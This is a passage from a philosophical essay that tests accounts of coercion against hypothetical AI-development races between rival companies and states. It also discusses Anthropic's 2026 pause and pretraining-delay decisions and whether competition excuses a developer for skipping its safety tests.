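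In his dissent, which the disarmament group LASG has published, Judge Schwebel argued that deterrence inherently involves a threat to use nuclear weapons, and that five of the world's major powers had practised it. This is a reasonable legal argument, since international law develops partly from what states do, but it is a poor moral argument because powerful states have done many things that were wrong.

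A moralizer can accept that nuclear threats are sometimes permissible without giving up the connection between coercion and wrongdoing. A threat to kill civilians may be wrong in itself and still be the lesser evil if the alternative is a world war. On this view, the nuclear state coerces its enemy into not invading, because it threatens to violate the rights of the enemy's civilians, but it has a strong enough reason to make the threat. The enemy's government has little ground for complaint, because it had no right to invade anyone.

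Rovia's threat to cut the power to Cardia's dangerous training run is easier to defend than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation comes after the harm and prevents none of it, whereas sabotage would stop the run before it hurt anybody. Rovia would be justified in carrying out its threat, so it needs no exception to the rule against threatening wrongful acts. It would need that exception if it escalated to the last stage and threatened Cardia's cities.

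The same exception is harder to apply to Rovia's threat against the flood-forecasting model. Rovia could admit that disabling a harmless project would be wrong, but argue that the threat is permissible because it keeps both countries from racing. But nuclear deterrence, at its most defensible, stops an enemy from launching an attack it has no right to launch, whereas Rovia would be stopping Cardia from doing something it is entitled to do. Rovia would also be more likely to end up carrying out its threat, because two governments can easily disagree about whether a training run is destabilizing, while everyone can recognise a nuclear attack.

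## Checking whether the pressured developer had a reasonable alternative

A wrongful threat is coercive only if its target could not reasonably have refused it. Suppose Rigel's letter about the joint training run passes the wrongfulness test, because Rigel would lose money by giving its model away and would do it only to punish Castor. Castor signed, began training in March and never finished its safety tests. Castor must also pass the choice test by showing that it had no reasonable alternative to signing.

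### Why the choice test is a moral judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wertheimer's contrast between signing a contract and committing murder, each under threat of the same beating. Signing the contract mostly harms the person who signs, while the murder kills somebody else. We expect people to endure more rather than give in when giving in would do more harm to others. A simpler test that counted only the threatened person's own suffering would excuse the murderer as readily as the signer.

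Rigel's letter can therefore lead to two verdicts on Castor's choice. If refusing would have bankrupted Castor, a court might find that it had no reasonable alternative to signing and release it from the contract, since the contract mainly hurt Castor. But suppose a criminal then uses the untested model to break into a hospital's network, and patients die. Bankruptcy would have cost Castor's investors their money and forced its engineers to look for new jobs. Those harms are bad, but it is hard to excuse the patients' deaths by saying that the threat of bankruptcy left Castor no choice.

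### What Castor could have done instead

Castor could have slowed down. How much it would have lost by doing so depends mostly on how far ahead it was. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that spent four months on tests could therefore lose its lead over its American competitors, though probably not over its Chinese ones.

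The pressured developer could also have specialised. A company that sells programming tools doesn't need the best model for every task, and customers who have built their software around its tools are slow to leave. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says Anthropic has many such customers but warns that they rely on predictable release dates. A specialist also earns less than a company that leads in every area, and may find it harder to raise money for the next data centre.

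If Castor's aim was to make AI safer, it could have published its safety work for competitors to copy. This would give away research it had paid for, but wouldn't require Castor to lead. Amodei says a company's good example has more effect when the company leads the industry, but has some effect even when it doesn't. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to accept second place. But a company too far behind might lose the staff and models it needs for useful safety research, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone.

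Asking for regulation is easy, but the results are slow and uncertain, and any law would bind Castor too. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, argue that a company that blames competition for its choices should, by its own logic, campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, they thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its argument required. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that included a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a slower American industry would leave Chinese companies less to copy, since they learn from American models and may steal American methods. This is a reply to the common objection that a law like Amodei's would only help China.

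Leaving the frontier would be Castor's most damaging option, because its best researchers would probably go to Rigel and might never come back. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) makes light of a similar worry about society as a whole. She compares people who fear that a halt to AI would last forever to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. This is persuasive about a halt by everyone, since the technology would still be there to restart, but a single company has more reason to fear that it couldn't return.

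Castor could have combined these options by slowing down a little, selling to fewer kinds of customer and lobbying for a law. To pass the choice test, it would have to show that no reasonable combination was open to it.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are the best available evidence of what a leading developer can afford, and they point in both directions.

In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund describe three options that it had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but relied on an escape clause in a footnote, which allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent ones. That would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why,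 as it did. Williams and Freund preferred this option because they thought it more honest.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. An alternative can be unreasonable because it is ruinous or because it is useless, and Kaplan was claiming that stopping would be useless. If true, that would justify continuing whether or not anyone had threatened Anthropic. The situation Anthropic feared had also not yet arisen, so in February it was giving up a promise about the future. No competitor was forcing it to release a dangerous model at the time.

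In November Anthropic slowed down by delaying its next pretraining run for at least six weeks. According to Rojas, it also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It did this even though OpenAI and Google had kept up frequent updates. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement. It therefore also risked disappointing new shareholders. A similarly rich developer that says it couldn't delay for six weeks would have to explain how its position was worse.

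But six weeks may have been a small sacrifice. Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale, and Amodei expected the smaller experiments that continued to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reported a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thought this was a slight underestimate.

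That estimate measures the benefit to the public, which can be much smaller than the loss to the company. A bakery that opens six weeks late loses six weeks of sales even if the town hardly notices. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He could be right about Anthropic's lead even if Lifland is right about the danger.

Other ways of slowing down seem to achieve more. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland estimated that if this lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence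 by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

So a leading developer can slow down somewhat while its rivals continue, but that may not be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would probably require an international agreement. A developer that says it can't delay that long alone is probably right, but that doesn't excuse skipping four months of tests.

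### A lead of two months and a delay of four

Some invented figures help to distinguish losses Castor couldn't afford from losses it could afford but wanted to avoid. Suppose that if Castor refuses to sign and skips its tests, its next model will come out two months before Rigel's free one. If it refuses and completes all four months of tests, its model will come out two months after Rigel's. Castor loses $300 million for each month in which Rigel's free model is newer than anything Castor sells, and it has $2 billion in the bank.

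Suppose also that an undetected flaw in Castor's next model could cause an accident that kills 10,000 people. The chance of such an accident is 3 percent without tests, 1.5 percent after two months of tests and 1 percent after four.

| Castor's choice | Lost revenue | Expected deaths from its next model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and skip the tests | None | 300 |
| Refuse and test for two months | None | 150 |
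| Refuse and test for four months | $600 million | 100 |

Castor fails the choice test here because it had enough of a lead to refuse, test for two months and still release its model on the same day as Rigel. Those tests would have prevented 150 expected deaths.

The other two months are harder to judge. They would cost $600 million and prevent 50 expected deaths, or $12 million per death prevented. Castor could survive the loss, but people disagree about how much a company must spend to save a life, and some would think it reasonable to stop after two months. If Castor had only $400 million and nobody would lend it more, it would have a stronger excuse for stopping then. It would have no excuse in either case for running no tests at all.

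With no lead, Castor would lose $600 million by testing for two months, or $4 million for each expected death prevented. Its excuse would be better than before but still weak. It would be strong only if the tests did little good. If they reduced expected deaths from 101 to 100, for example, Castor could reasonably say that nobody should have to lose $600 million to prevent one expected death.

### Whether the race is worth winning

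The figures assume that Castor benefits from staying ahead. Grace, who compared AI to the Trojan horse, doubts this. She also imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are making a mistake, and a newcomer who copied them would make the same mistake.

Suppose that racing raises Castor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, from 30 to 50 percent, but also raises the chance that AI kills everyone by 5 points, from 5 to 10 percent. For a purely selfish director, racing makes sense only if winning matters to her at least a quarter as much as staying alive. Some founders may care that much about winning, but most employees probably don't, so holding back would be better for them even if Rigel won.

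This weakens Castor's excuse, because it is hard to call an alternative unreasonable if it leaves someone better off. Castor could reply that it didn't know it would be better off, and an honest mistake might still excuse it, since people under pressure have to act on what they can reasonably believe. But its directors should then be able to show that they had studied the question, and "everyone else was racing" would be poor evidence that they had. Grace especially worries that people use the claim that winning is vital to justify imposing great burdens on others, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume nobody else could be persuaded to stop.

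### Racing so that someone worse does not win

A developer is more sympathetic if it races because it fears what a careless rival would do with the lead. Suppose Castor completes its tests but trains larger models sooner than it would like because it thinks Rigel is reckless. Castor could withstand the consequences of slowing down, but it believes that slowing down would be wrong.

RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely if AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent when anyone else does. Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he says that authoritarian states must not get there first.

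The bet also depends on how racing affects the care both companies take. If Castor has an even chance of winning, racing gives the world a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, the average of 80 percent if Castor wins and 60 percent if its rival does. If Castor stops, the chance is 60 percent. But if racing makes both companies hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 10 percentage points whoever wins, Castor should stop. A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs some evidence about the size of that effect, in addition to believing that its rival is less likely to produce a good outcome.

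If Castor is right about the bet, Rigel's recklessness has left Castor with two bad options, and Castor takes the less harmful one because it cares about other people. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan, 2014) examines cases that look similar. In one, a villain will kill fifty hostages unless you kill an innocent person she hates. In another, she wants to kill a man in an alley but has no clear shot, so she throws a bomb towards thirty children. She expects a passer-by to pick it up and throw it in the only direction that is safe for the children, which is towards the man. The passer-by does so, and the man dies.

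Bazargan calls both cases moral coercion. The villain deliberately makes it impossible to prevent both harms, so that a decent person will choose the lesser harm, which is the one the villain wants. She makes a conditional threat in the hostage case but demands nothing of the passer-by in the bomb case, which Bazargan therefore calls passive coercion. In both cases, the villain exploits the victim's concern for others. If the passer-by had been indifferent to the children, the plan would have failed.

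This is the best argument that plain scaling could be coercive, because it doesn't require a demand. But the rival must still want the result. If Castor stopped caring about what Rigel's model might do, Castor would slow down, and Rigel would be delighted. An indifferent rival isn't exploiting Castor's conscience, because it gains nothing from it.

A rival with a different business might use a developer's scruples to make it race. Suppose Rigel also rents out data centres, and Castor is its largest customer. Rigel starts a reckless training run because it knows that Castor's worried directors will rent more computing power to stay ahead. Rigel has then used the directors' scruples much as the villain used the passer-by's. Wertheimer's tests would still not apply, because Rigel has made no proposal. Bazargan doesn't mind if others keep the word "coercion" for conditional threats, as long as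 they recognise what the two kinds of case have in common.

Even proof of such a scheme would help Castor less than it might hope. In Bazargan's variation on the alley case, a bomb left over from a war rolls off a roof by accident. The passer-by sees the same thing, has the same options and throws the bomb in the same direction. It would be strange to hold her more responsible for the man's death than if a villain had thrown the bomb. Bazargan concludes that having few options reduces a person's responsibility, but that coercion doesn't reduce it any further.

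A villain does affect who should pay. The dead man's family should seek compensation from her before turning to the passer-by, because she could have prevented both harms. An indifferent but reckless Rigel falls between the villain and the accident, like a landlord who knew there was an old bomb on his roof and left it there. The people Castor's model harms could fairly ask Rigel for part of the compensation, although Rigel never coerced anyone.

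Bazargan also thinks that people have some right to refuse to be used, even if refusing leads to a slightly worse result, and that a harm counts for more when someone deliberately causes it through you. Neither consideration applies when the bomb falls by accident. So if Castor could prove that Rigel was exploiting its scruples, it would have more reason to refuse to race than if Rigel were just careless.

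## How non-moralized accounts classify the same cases

Most verdicts so far have gone against the claimant, partly because Wertheimer's first test requires a wrongful threat and lawful competition rarely wrongs a competitor. Castor might have a stronger claim under a non-moralized account, which doesn't consider what Rigel owed it. If a police officer coerces an armed man by lawfully ordering him to drop his gun, perhaps Rigel can coerce Castor by lawfully building a model.

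Small changes in the facts can change how a case is classified. In the scaling-with-a-demand case, Rigel had planned to sell its model but again threatens to give it away at a loss, solely to punish Castor if it refuses the joint training run. Castor's directors sign because they believe a free rival model would bankrupt the company. Castor refuses the pause pledge and keeps racing.

### One race and two baselines

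Suppose Castor's business is worth 100 if Rigel doesn't scale, 60 if only Rigel scales, and 80 if both companies do. Once Rigel has decided to scale, Castor can have 60 by not scaling or 80 by scaling too. Whether this leaves Castor worse off depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Castor holds back (60) | Castor races (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Rigel holds still (100) | 40 worse off | 20 worse off |
| Rigel scales, as everyone expected, and Castor holds back (60) | No change | 20 better off |

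People who say that a rival forced them to race usually have the first row in mind. Rigel's scaling left Castor 40 worse off, and racing recovered only half of that loss. The second row assumes that Rigel will scale. If Rigel has released a stronger model every year for five years, nobody expected it to stop, and 100 is the value of an outcome that was never likely. If Castor had expected both companies to scale, its baseline would be 80, and racing would leave it as well off as it expected to be.

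The expected-course baseline is non-moralized if it is taken purely as a prediction, but it then depends heavily on history. If Rigel had announced a year off and then started training anyway, Castor could reasonably have expected 100, and the same training run would have left it 40 below its baseline. Racing therefore makes others worse off than expected when a company breaks a long pause to do it, but not when the company has always raced.

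Even a loss of 40 doesn't show that Rigel coerced Castor, because the baseline sorts proposals into threats and offers, and in plain scaling Rigel has proposed nothing. The baseline matters more for the letter about the joint training run. Castor expected Rigel to sell its model, so the free release would leave Castor worse off than expected, which makes the proposal a threat. Castor doesn't have to show that it had a right to a market without free models. If Rigel had always given its models away, the same letter would contain only an offer to share the next model.

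The pause pledge is an offer on this baseline because Castor expected Rigel to keep scaling. On these figures it is a good offer, since Castor would have 100 if everyone accepted, compared with 80 in the race.

On Gorr's preference baseline, Castor starts from 100 no matter how long Rigel has been scaling. The pause pledge then counts as a threat, because refusing it leaves Castor with 80. But on this baseline most ordinary commercial proposals also count as threats, as in the earlier case of the customers who wanted free electricity.

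### Offers from someone who has blocked the alternatives

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) looked for a way to tell, without first deciding whether capitalism is just, whether employers coerce their workers. He kept the expected course of events as the test for threats, but argued that some offers coerce too. In his view, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer some other starting position, that position is feasible, and the person making the offer actively prevents the recipient from having it.

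Zimmerman illustrated this with two factories on an island. The owner of the first kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a job much worse than any on the mainland. The owner of the second factory, where the jobs are just as bad, reaches the man before the kidnapper returns and makes the same offer. Either job is better than starving, and both owners exploit him. But Zimmerman thought that only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only the kidnapper is keeping the man from the mainland.

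Nozick's slave case has a similar explanation. The owner offers to skip a beating while keeping the slave from being free, so we can judge the offer coercive without appealing to anyone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement may be mostly about words. In the island case, the kidnapping is arguably the coercion, and the job offer merely takes advantage of it.

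Zimmerman also imagined a seller who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick customer an outrageous price. He was inclined to call this coercion. A seller who charged the same price after an accident destroyed everyone else's penicillin would only be exploiting the customer. Suppose Rigel quietly buys nearly all of next year's AI chips and then offers Castor a share if it joins the training run. Rigel may have violated nobody's rights, so this would probably not be coercion under Wertheimer's first test, but it would be by Zimmerman's reasoning.

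The verdict on American chip restrictions could change as well. If the United States offered to lift them in return for a change in Chinese policy, the offer would be coercive on Wertheimer's account only if China had a right to the chips. On Zimmerman's account, it would be enough that China strongly preferred to buy them, that it feasibly could, and that the United States was stopping companies from selling them.

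The reason for the restrictions might matter too. Zimmerman compared two prosecutors who charge a defendant with drug trafficking and then offer a plea bargain. One believes he can prove the charge, while the other has a weak case and wants to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thought only the second prosecutor's offer was coercive, though he was unsure whether intention always matters. Similarly, restrictions that a government adopted for security and later offered to trade away look less coercive than restrictions it adopted to have something to trade.

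Plain scaling seems to meet some of these conditions. Castor would strongly prefer Rigel to hold still, Rigel could do so, and it is Rigel's own scaling that takes this possibility away. But Rigel has made Castor no offer. Zimmerman's measure of pressure doesn't fit either. If u is the value of an outcome to the recipient, a proposal coerces only if

u(comply and avoid the penalty) − u(refuse and suffer it) ≥ n

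where n is a threshold that he doubted anyone could set precisely. A highwayman easily passes it, and someone who threatens to tie your shoelaces together does not. Castor gains 20 by racing, which might seem to pass if n were 10. But the formula assumes that compliance makes the penalty go away. Rigel scales whether or not Castor races, so the 80 that Castor gets by racing already includes the supposed penalty.

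The result also depends on how much scaling we remove from the comparison. Suppose Castor has five rivals. If only Rigel had not scaled, the other four would have taken most of the same customers, and Castor's 60 might rise to 62. It would reach 100 only if none of the five had scaled. Zimmerman met this problem with wages, because in a perfectly competitive market a worker loses nothing when one employer withdraws an offer that all the others are making. He thought we could instead imagine a world without any offers of that type. Castor could use the same method to complain about the race as a whole, but the comparison would then have to exclude Castor's own scaling too.

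### Pressure on the will

Joel Feinberg used no baseline and measured pressure by how the recipient feels about the alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he required a credible threat from someone who has taken control of the recipient's options, so that she can't both refuse and escape the consequences. If those conditions are met, the pressure depends on how frightening or unwelcome she finds the consequences, so a person with a dire fear of pats on the back could be coerced by the threat of one.

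On this account, Rigel's letter coerces Castor if the directors were frightened enough, even if they had plenty of cash and had misread their finances. A nervous board would therefore have a better claim to have been coerced than a calm one in the same position. Very tempting offers can coerce too. Kiener reports that Feinberg counted the millionaire's offer to pay for a child's treatment in return for sex with the mother as coercive, although the millionaire had not caused her situation.

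Plain scaling can be just as frightening. It even removes an option, since Castor can no longer spend four months on tests and keep all its customers. But Feinberg's conditions still don't hold, because Castor has received no demand it could refuse or obey.

Harry Frankfurt set a much higher standard. A coercive threat, he wrote, arouses a desire so powerful that it moves the victim to act whether or not she thinks doing so is reasonable. He wanted a definition on which coercion removes moral responsibility, and ordinary fear doesn't remove it. A minister with ten minutes to answer an ultimatum might meet this standard, but directors who spend three weeks discussing Rigel's letter with their lawyers fall far short of it.

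Frankfurt is hard to class as a non-moralizer because he also held that the coercer must take improper advantage of having the victim in his power. Garnett lists him with the moralizers. Zimmerman offers a counterexample to Frankfurt's requirement, taken from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He owes the college nothing and his demand is just, yet Zimmerman thinks the threat is coercive. An investor who threatened to stop funding Castor unless it restored its safety tests would be making a similar threat.

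### What the rival intends and what it can enforce

Other philosophers start with the coercer. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* quotes three features that Grant Lamond thought crucial to coercive threats. The threatened consequence is unwelcome to the recipient, the threatener proposes it for that reason, and the threatener is committed to bringing it about if the recipient doesn't comply.

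Rigel's letter has all three of Lamond's features, since Rigel would give its model away only to hurt Castor. If the free release were Rigel's next-best business plan, the letter would lack the second feature, and Rigel would not be coercing Castor even if the release ruined Castor. The pause pledge also lacks the second feature, because Rigel keeps scaling to make money, regardless of how Castor feels about it.

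Lamond's conditions count some very small threats as coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of seating a social rival between two bores at dinner, which is unkind but hardly needs a special moral justification. Rigel would make a coercive threat by Lamond's three features if it said it would hold its launch party on the same night as Castor's unless Castor changed the date.

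Joan McGregor explains coercion in terms of bargaining power. A stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers a significant evil such as the loss of life, health or security, and the stronger takes advantage of this. Two large companies with their own customers and data centres probably don't have this relationship. Castor would be much closer to it if it rented all its computing power from Rigel and had no other supplier. The loss of security that Cardia fears is exactly the kind of evil McGregor meant, but Rovia isn't bargaining with Cardia. Her account would become relevant if Rovia used its lead to get better terms in a treaty.

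*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) revived an older view that coercion is the use of power to enforce decisions about what other people may do. The clearest examples are killing, injuring or imprisoning people, or threatening to do so. Cutting people off from food, tools or the banking system can have a similar effect. On this view, the victim need not feel any pressure, so a law against murder coerces even people who would never kill anyone.

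Rigel's free release would take Castor's revenue, but Castor could still train models, hire people and sell products while its money lasted. The letter therefore threatens Castor's interests much more than its ability to act, so on Anderson's account it is probably not coercive. If Rigel ran the only data centres Castor could use and threatened to lock it out, the threat would look more like exclusion from the banks. Anderson makes an exception where the weaker party is at fault, so a developer that had ignored repeated warnings about relying on one supplier would have a weaker complaint.

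The verdicts change most in cases involving states, which have the power to enforce decisions. Rovia's threat to cut the power to Cardia's dangerous training run is not coercive on a moralized account, but it is on Anderson's, just as it would be if the model were harmless and only forecast floods.

Anderson defends this result in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* by considering private groups that enforce admirable aims. A state may stop a benevolent association from imposing its own laws and taxes, even if the association's purposes are as good as the state's. The natural explanation is that the association is using coercion, so we must be able to recognise coercion without first judging its purpose. Similarly, if engineers at Rigel threatened to sabotage a training run at Castor, a government could reasonably forbid this even if the engineers were right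 that the run was dangerous. A moralizer could reply that the government has other reasons to forbid it, such as the likelihood that the next group of engineers will be wrong.

### Acting under someone else's will

Garnett's second concept of coercion, subjection to another person's will, is non-moralized. When one person controls another by arranging her options, three conditions hold:

- She acts because she believes it is her only way to avoid something bad enough to leave her no real choice.
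- The other person has acted to get her to do it, either by making that belief true or by causing her to hold it.
- The other person's reasons for wanting her to do it are not simply the reasons that move her.

Rigel's letter meets all three conditions. Castor's directors think signing is the only way to save the company, Rigel wrote the letter to make them sign, and Rigel wants the joint run for its own profit. If another developer had offered Castor an acceptable partnership, the first condition would fail, because Castor could have turned Rigel down.

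Like Nozick, Garnett leaves open whether someone who coerces an act also coerces the means to it. In his example, a mafia boss demands money by Friday, and the victim can raise it only by pawning his guitar. The question is whether the boss also coerces him into pawning it. If Castor wants to blame Rigel for the tests that the March start left no time to finish, it has to hold that coercion extends to the means.

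The third condition matters for pause pledges. Suppose Rigel had made its pledge only because it feared a catastrophe, and Castor had accepted it out of the same fear. However frightened Castor was, it would not have acted under a foreign will, because both companies wanted the same thing for the same reason. Garnett gives the example of someone who hands a painkiller to a person in terrible pain. The patient is not subject to a foreign will if the giver only wants to relieve the pain. But if the pill is a new drug that the giver also wants to test, the patient is subject to a foreign will as far as the testing goes. Rigel would be like the giver who wants to test the drug if it also hoped to freeze its lead.

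In plain scaling, Rigel isn't trying to get Castor to do anything, so the second condition fails. Garnett also describes a weaker relation that doesn't require such an aim. For example, a woman caters to her husband's wishes because he is violent when he doesn't get his way, though he is too self-absorbed to notice the effect. He isn't coercing her in Garnett's sense, but she is still subject to his will. A small supplier that lives in fear of losing Rigel's business might be in a similar position. Castor is not, since Rigel would much rather it didn't race.

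### Whether wrongfulness is the main divide

The table below gives the most likely answer to whether the rival coerced the claimant into what it did.

| Account | Plain scaling | Scaling with a demand | Pause pledge | State AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer (moralized) | No | Only if the threat was wrongful and Castor had no reasonable alternative | No | No |
| Expected course | No | Yes | No, it was an offer | No |
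| Gorr | No | Yes | No, Castor defied the threat | No |
| Zimmerman | No | Yes | No, it was an offer that Castor refused | No |
| Feinberg | No | Yes | No, Castor refused | No |
| Frankfurt | No | No, the directors could still deliberate | No | No |
| Lamond | No | Yes | No, Rigel scales for its own reasons | No |
| McGregor | No | Only if Castor depends on Rigel | No | No |
| Anderson | No | Probably not | No | No, unless Rovia uses or threatens force |
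| Garnett | No | Yes | No, Castor refused | No |

Every account in the table classifies plain scaling the same way, so dropping the wrongfulness test doesn't help a claimant whose rival demanded nothing. Changing Rigel's letter one fact at a time shows why. If the threatened release is permissible rather than wrongful, Wertheimer's verdict changes from coercion to hard bargaining, while Feinberg's and Garnett's stay the same. If the release is wrongful but Rigel drops the demand and gives the model away whatever Castor does, Castor is worse off than before because it can no longer prevent the release by signing. Yet neither Wertheimer nor his opponents in the table would say that Rigel had coerced Castor into anything.

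In *Coercion, voluntary exchange, and the Austrian School of Economics*, Megger and Wysocki (2022) also try to define threats and coercion without moral terms, but they base their definitions on the coercer's intentions.

Coercion may not need a demand. On Anderson's account, Rovia could coerce Cardia by disabling its data centre without demanding anything, and Garnett counts pushing someone through a door as coercion. Bazargan's villain, who threw a bomb so that a passer-by would redirect it, made no demand either. But in each of these cases one party is trying to control what another does or can do, and a rival that merely competes is not trying to do that.

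The dispute over wrongfulness matters most when a permissible threat is hard to resist. It can also matter when a wrongful threat is easy to resist. Garnett imagines a customs official who threatens to seize one of a very rich traveller's many neckties unless the traveller pays a $100 bribe. Replacing the tie would cost $110, so the traveller pays. In Garnett's moralized sense, the official has coerced the traveller, who may demand his money back. But the traveller could easily have refused, so he was never subject to the official's will.

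### If all bargaining is coercive

Castor could have drawn on a broader concept of coercion from Hale (1923). *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* attacked the belief that an economy is free of coercion as long as the government leaves it alone. A factory owner can keep everyone else out of the factory because the police will remove trespassers, and can therefore set the terms on which people work there. Hale called this coercion, and said the same of workers who withhold their labour until the owner pays them more. Hale's later essay, *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, again argued that freedom of contract involved more coercion than people generally realised.

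On this view, Rigel's letter is coercive whether or not Rigel would profit from a free release. The pause pledge is coercive too, because Rigel withholds something the others want until they meet its terms. Even plain scaling involves a little coercion, because the law lets Rigel keep Castor away from its models and chips. Castor can do the same to Rigel, so each company coerces the other, and both coerce any customer who has to pay. The view fits the state programme less well, because no world police force protects Rovia's laboratory from Cardia.

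*Are Markets Coercive?* (May 2026) objects that Hale's concept of coercion is too broad to be useful. According to the author's summary, if coercion is everywhere, it can't pick out the arrangements worth criticising. The article argues that, by Hale's reasoning, someone who declines to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it, since the law also protects a person's right to keep both kidneys. The total amount of coercion would also be the same in Sweden as in North Korea, because moving a right from one person to another only moves the power to exclude.

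Hale could accept much of this. "To call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it," he wrote, and he aimed to show that regulation doesn't bring coercion into a market that had none. The objection is stronger against those who want to use his concept to condemn something, as Castor would, because Castor would be accusing Rigel of something that every company does every day.

The article proposes keeping a factual definition but grading each case by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. A worker who must accept dangerous conditions from a town's only employer or go hungry suffers significant coercion, while a worker with many possible employers and unemployment insurance suffers much less. By these standards, Castor's complaint about plain scaling is trivial, because Castor keeps its staff, its chips and most of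 its choices. A start-up that can train models only on Rigel's machines, and only on Rigel's terms, has a more serious complaint.

Grading the losses is a clear improvement on treating every case alike, but it requires value judgements, so the moral disagreement returns at the second step. Someone who thinks it very important for a company to keep its lead will grade Castor's loss higher than someone who thinks Castor should have finished its tests.

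### What a non-moralized verdict is worth

Even if Castor persuaded everyone that Rigel's letter was coercive in one of these senses, Castor would still need a moral reason why anyone should release it from the contract or blame it less. The same is true in the case of the armed man who wants his gun back.

Zimmerman thought coercion was prima facie wrong because it frustrates what people want, or because it uses their preferences as a mere means to someone else's ends. On his view, Rigel would have to justify its conduct, but it might be able to. Lamond also thought coercion needs a justification, and that one is often easy to find.

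Garnett also separates the harm of subjection from exploitation. Suppose a starving man sells a kidney for $1,000. If the buyer had paid a million dollars, the man would have had just as little choice, so the buyer would have coerced him just as much, though it would be harder to say the buyer exploited him. But subjection harms someone's life, and a company has no life to harm. If Rigel's letter did this kind of harm, it harmed Castor's directors and staff, most of whom could find other jobs.

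Even if Castor is right that Rigel coerced it, it might still be to blame for releasing an untested model. Wertheimer thought that someone who kills under threat may still have a choice. Zimmerman prefers to say that the threat coerces the killer as much as it would coerce someone into a lie, but that the killer has a much stronger obligation to resist.

A non-moralized verdict can sometimes help show that someone has been wronged. Garnett compares severe subjection to the position of someone whose neighbour has lawfully bought all the land around her, so that she can't leave home. People may have a right to some minimum of free movement, and perhaps also of freedom from other people's wills. If so, a company that controlled nearly all the world's computing power might wrong the people who depended on it, even if it had bought every chip lawfully. Rigel has no such control over Castor if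 it only builds a better model.
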